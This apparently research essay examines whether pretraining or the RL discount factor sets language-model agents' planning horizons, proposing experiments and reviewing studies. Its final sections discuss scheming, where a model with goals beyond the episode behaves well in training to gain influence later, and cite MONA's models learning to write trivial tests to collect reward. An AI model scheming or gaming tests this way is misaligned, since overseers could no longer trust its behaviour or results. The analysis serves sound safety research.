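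Tuning may not shift every model's patience in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. The study did not measure patience, but it shows that a tuned model's answers are a poor guide to those of its base model.

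An agent's decisions also differ from a choice between payments because the delays are measured in turns and tool calls rather than months, and the agent often has to notice for itself that extra work now will help later. A model that recommends saving for retirement may still guess what counts as a duplicate customer instead of asking. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn tasks to future work. A more relevant test would use tasks in which a first step takes extra work and helps only several turns later, vary that delay, and record how long it must be before the model stops taking the step.

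## Telling pretraining and the discount apart as causes of a model's horizon

Suppose a test shows that a trained agent does extra work only when the work helps within about ten turns. The agent may have learned this habit in pretraining or from reinforcement learning with a discount. Testing the finished model can't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires comparing several models that differ only in the discount used in training.

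### A reward now or a larger one later

A researcher could train copies of one base model in one environment and change only γ_turn. On each task, the model can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of m that arrives k turns later. Waiting has the higher discounted return when

m > 1 / γ_turn^k

At γ_turn = 0.9 and k = 10, the later reward must be about 2.9 times as large. The break-even values for other settings are:

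| γ_turn | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training needs to include later rewards on both sides of these values. If m were always 4 after ten turns, training at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would favour waiting every time, and there would be no reason to expect the models to differ. After training, the researcher finds the value of m at which a model chooses each option equally often. This gives an implied discount factor, m^(−1/k), to compare with the γ_turn used in training.

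Other settings must not shorten the horizon by accident. If training uses a critic, λ should be 1, and the turn limit must be long enough to include the longest delay. Every episode should have the same length, so that the model can't learn to prefer short conversations. The pretrained model, before any RL, serves as the baseline.

The researcher would then test the models at longer delays than any in training, and in unfamiliar domains. A model trained on an investment game, for example, could face the customer file and have to decide whether to ask about duplicates. The possible results point to different sources:

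| Result | Likely source of the horizon |
|---|---|
| All trained models have the same implied discount factor as the untrained one | Pretraining |
| The trained models agree with one another but not with the untrained one | Something in the training other than the discount |
| The implied factor follows γ_turn, but only at the trained delays | The discount, as a rule for that task |
| The implied factor follows γ_turn at longer delays and in new domains too | The discount, as a general habit |

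A model may also take the small reward because it never worked out that a larger one was available. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore fits separate parameters for discounting and limited planning to a model's choices. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that judged each step only by how good it looked at the time became much less accurate as questions required longer plans. A researcher can check for limited planning by running the test once with the payoffs stated in the prompt and once with payoffs that the model has to discover.

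The prompt should not mention a discount. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models played an endless donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most cooperated more when the factor was higher. A model can evidently adjust its horizon to the situation described in its prompt without its weights changing.

No published study seems to train a language model on this choice at several discounts, so the test is a proposal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that developers rarely explore values other than the usual γ = 1, which may be one reason. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) provides a suitable environment. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. The agent can take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps, or wait until the end for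 2. Waiting from the start is the better policy when γ_turn is above about 0.966. The benchmark evaluates existing models, but a researcher could also train a model in it.

The closest training experiment is in *GEM* (2025), which introduces a collection of environments for training agents. *GEM* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base at several discounts to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the hidden number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns and moved the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. But a quick success was the best outcome at every γ below 1, so the model never had to choose between a reward now and a larger one later. IterPO's comparison of γ = 0 with γ = 0.9 did involve such choices, but it measured returns on the negotiation tasks used for training and did not test whether the longer horizon carried over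 to other domains.

### What multi-turn training adds to the starting model

Another approach is to compare a model before and after multi-turn training. The success rate can rise either because the model learned something new or because it became more reliable at what it could already do, so researchers also measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a Pass@8 of 57%. If training raises Pass@1 but leaves Pass@K unchanged at large K, it has mainly improved reliability.

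Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, added a turn limit to this measure. Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of K rollouts succeeds when each can have at most T turns. If c of n rollouts at that limit succeed, the estimate is

Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K rollouts from n. Raising K shows whether more attempts help, and raising T shows whether longer interaction does.

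Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, equipped with a search tool, on 200 questions. The hardest test questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. Both models' scores levelled off at two rounds, so training did not teach the model to use longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain by saying that training shifted probability towards successful strategies the starting model already had.

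They nonetheless conclude that training expanded what the agent can do, but a net gain of four questions is too little evidence for that. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Also, a model that solves a question in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of never solving it in 64 attempts.

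Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used Pass@(K,T) on a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to cross a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), revise programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), call tools (BFCL) and query databases (InterCode-SQL). The prompt stated how many turns remained. With the full number of turns, the trained models stayed ahead of the starting models as K rose to 128. With a quarter of the turns, the lead disappeared. The table gives Pass@8 in percent for the smaller model, trained with GRPO:

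| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the turns: untrained | Quarter: trained at full limit | Quarter: trained at mixed limits | All turns: untrained | All turns: trained at full limit | All turns: trained at mixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL, 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
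| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

The "mixed limits" columns show a method that Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix. For each group of rollouts, it draws a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum and tells the model that limit. Models trained this way did better when turns were scarce and at least as well otherwise, so how a model used its turns depended partly on where its training episodes ended. This is evidence that a training horizon can shape behaviour, but here the turn limit set that horizon, not the discount.

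To find out what training had improved, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same intermediate states and scored their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of states on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, but right after an error it did so in 65.7% and 67.3%. Its advantage also appeared late in a rollout rather than early. A model that had learned to look further ahead should make better early moves, so these results suggest that training improved persistence and recovery more than foresight.

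The scoring may have understated foresight. On DeepCoder-MT, an action's score was the share of tests that the program passed immediately, which leaves out anything the model could learn from a failed attempt. On FrozenLake, the score was the value of a move followed by perfect play, with a discount of 0.95 per move. A safe detour of two extra moves would lower that score by about 10%, although GRPO training gave a slow success the same reward as a fast one. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained with GiGPO, which used a discount of 0.95, the model chose better moves on FrozenLake than the untrained one. But GiGPO also assigns credit more finely by comparing actions taken from the same state, which could equally explain the improvement.

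A model can also succeed on longer tasks because it makes fewer mistakes per turn. If it makes the right move with probability 0.8 on each turn, it gets through 30 turns without a mistake 0.12% of the time. At 0.9, this rises to 4.2%, 34 times as often. Zhu and colleagues found signs that per-turn improvements accumulate in this way on command-line tasks. Under the starting model, the trained model's individual actions were almost as likely as the starting model's own, but the trained model's complete successful rollouts were far less likely than they were under the trained model. The first comparison covers only the actions, while the second also includes the reasoning before them, so part of the gap may come from a change in how the model reasons.

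### Whether training can lengthen a horizon that pretraining left short

Researchers can't tell what reinforcement learning added to commercial models, because the pretraining data are too large and poorly documented to rule out earlier exposure. Two groups therefore pretrained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO on problems of various lengths. GRPO raised Pass@1 on problems within the pretraining range, but never Pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised Pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20. In a related test, reinforcement learning could transfer skills to a new subject if 1% of the pretraining data had covered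 it, but not if only 0.1% had.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to make a target item by combining ingredients in the right order over several turns. A model pretrained only on tasks of up to five steps had a Pass@8 of 93% on such tasks and 0% on tasks of nine or more, so knowing the individual steps was not enough to chain them into longer sequences. When pretraining covered tasks of up to eight steps, Pass@8 on the long tasks was still under 3%. Adding 5% of the available long examples raised it to 11%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%.

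They then varied the quality of the plans in the pretraining data and applied reinforcement learning with a single reward for success. The figures are average success rates over short, medium and long tasks:

| Plans in pretraining | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Half poor | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
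| Two thirds poor | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

GRPO on long tasks raised one starting model's score by 12 points, left another's unchanged and slightly lowered the third's. The training objective was the same for all three, so whether a long training horizon helped depended on the starting model. The third model almost never completed a long task, so its GRPO groups usually contained no successes to reinforce. Distillation more than doubled the third model's score, because a teacher scored every token whether or not the rollout succeeded. The model could therefore learn to plan better, but not from an outcome reward on tasks it almost always failed.

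Men and colleagues doubt that a rising Pass@K on long tasks shows a new ability. The starting model may have all the necessary knowledge but produce complete solutions too rarely for one to appear in eight or even 128 attempts. Zhu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, interpret similar gains as going beyond the starting model's observed limits. The disagreement matters less for choosing a discount, because either way an outcome reward can only reinforce rollouts that sometimes succeed. Neither this experiment nor the one with arithmetic problems varied γ.

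### Reasons to expect the starting model to dominate

Training explores by sampling from the model's current behaviour, so even with the same rewards and discount, the model's starting habits can determine whether training makes it more or less patient. In the marshmallow task at γ_turn = 0.99, holding out for all 20 steps is worth 1.64, compared with 1 for eating at once. If the starting model eats with probability 10% at each step, waiting one more step has an average return of 1.03, so training makes it more patient. If it eats with probability 50%, waiting one more step returns only 0.98 on average, because the model will almost certainly eat soon and waiting just delays the reward. Training then makes it less patient.

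A KL penalty also holds the model near its starting behaviour. For a single choice between two options, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the starting odds by e^(ΔG/β), where ΔG is the difference in discounted return. Suppose the starting model waits for a reward of 2 after ten turns only 5% of the time, and otherwise takes 1 now. The best policy then waits this often:

| γ_turn | ΔG for waiting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
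|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.3% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 27% | almost always |
| 1 | 1.00 | 99.9% | almost always |

At γ_turn = 0.95 and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, waiting has the higher return, but the model usually keeps its pretrained habit. Zhu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which would have little effect on a choice like this one. How strongly the penalty favours pretrained behaviour therefore depends on β, which developers can look up in the configuration.

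The third reason is that outcome rewards carry little information. A reward for success or failure carries at most one bit per episode, and 0.29 bits if the model succeeds 5% of the time. The rewards from the 259,200 rollouts in CANOPY's main run therefore carried at most about 32 kilobytes. Pretraining uses vastly more text, including many examples of people planning ahead, so it is the more plausible source of detailed knowledge about which preparations help later.

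### Reasons to expect the discount to dominate

However, choosing between habits that a model already has takes very little information. If a model has learned to imitate both patient and impatient people, a few bits could be enough to make it consistently patient. Thousands of updates in the same direction can also turn a rare behaviour into the usual one, if training samples it often enough for the change to begin. Zhu and colleagues cite work reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning extended what models could do, which suggests that short runs may understate its influence.

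The discount also matters more when episodes have many turns. After three turns, a reward keeps 97% of its weight at γ_turn = 0.99 and 73% at 0.9, so the two objectives often agree on the best action. After 30 turns, it keeps 74% at 0.99 and only 4% at 0.9, so two runs with these discounts reward quite different behaviour even if they start from the same model.

The strongest evidence that the discount affects a model's horizon comes from rewards that the model can reach only by preparing for them. Ordinary habits don't earn such a reward, and training reinforces the preparation only if credit extends back far enough to reach it. In MONA's test-writing experiment, only the models whose first step received credit for the second step's reward learned to write trivial tests. The others kept writing thorough tests, as they had before training, which supports the view that the starting model matters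 too.

The effects of pretraining and the discount therefore can't simply be added together. The discount probably matters most in tasks that the model practised for a long time, sometimes trying both options. In unfamiliar domains, the model has less behaviour from reinforcement learning to draw on, so its pretrained habits are more likely to show. To check this, a researcher could extend the proposed test to two starting models, one further trained on text by patient decision-makers and the other on text by impatient ones, and train each at every discount. If the gap between the models disappeared during training, the discount would have overridden their starting habits.

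### From rewarded consequences to goals

Even a clear result from this test would be about behaviour. A discount determines which consequences training rewards, but different aims can lead to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a coding agent trained on 20-turn episodes learns to write tests first because they save work later. It may have picked up a habit of writing tests, a desire for a high score at the end of the episode, or a concern for whether the software still works next year. If all three lead to the same actions during training, they earn the same rewards, so training does not directly favour any of them.

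A model can still develop goals that reach past the incentivized episode, the span over which training directly rewards consequences. Long tasks train a model to accept worse results now for better results later, and it could apply this to results that arrive after the episode ends. Training works against such a goal only if pursuing it lowers the reward within the episode. Carlsmith therefore thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals past the episode more likely. Such goals could motivate scheming, because a model that cares about what happens after training has a reason to behave well during training in order to gain influence later.

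Carlsmith applies this both to long episodes and to short ones that developers design to induce long-term optimization. A low discount factor therefore doesn't ensure that a model has a short horizon if the reward comes from a forecast of distant results, as in IterPO.

It is also unsafe to infer that a model is short-sighted because its training was. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this concern in 2020. A model that learns to choose whatever an overseer will approve may have to think about distant consequences, because the overseer thinks about them too. Ngo also raised other doubts about myopic training. It makes the overseer work out where a plan leads, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the agent. And an overseer who could judge every step perfectly could also define a perfect reward for the final result, so it is unclear what the short horizon adds in the ideal case.

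Real feedback has errors, and these do more damage over a long horizon. If a reward for results is slightly wrong, training can reinforce a harmful sequence of actions that nobody anticipated, as long as it ends in a high score. With step-by-step approval, an overseer would have to approve each step of that sequence in advance. The model may still have long-term goals from other sources, but removing the training incentive for them should make harmful long-term behaviour less likely. How much less likely is unknown, and depends on how many of the model's long-term goals come from pretraining.

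Extending the delayed-reward test could provide some evidence. A researcher could train copies of a model at different discounts, then give each one a chance to do slightly worse in the current episode for a benefit in a later one, such as by spending a turn documenting a fix for whoever handles the next conversation. No training episode would have rewarded this. If the copies trained with a higher γ_turn did it more often, that would suggest that training with a higher discount factor had extended their horizon past the end of the episode. If every copy did it as often as the model did before this training, pretraining would be the more likely source. The motive would remain uncertain in both cases, since a model may document its work simply because good engineers do.
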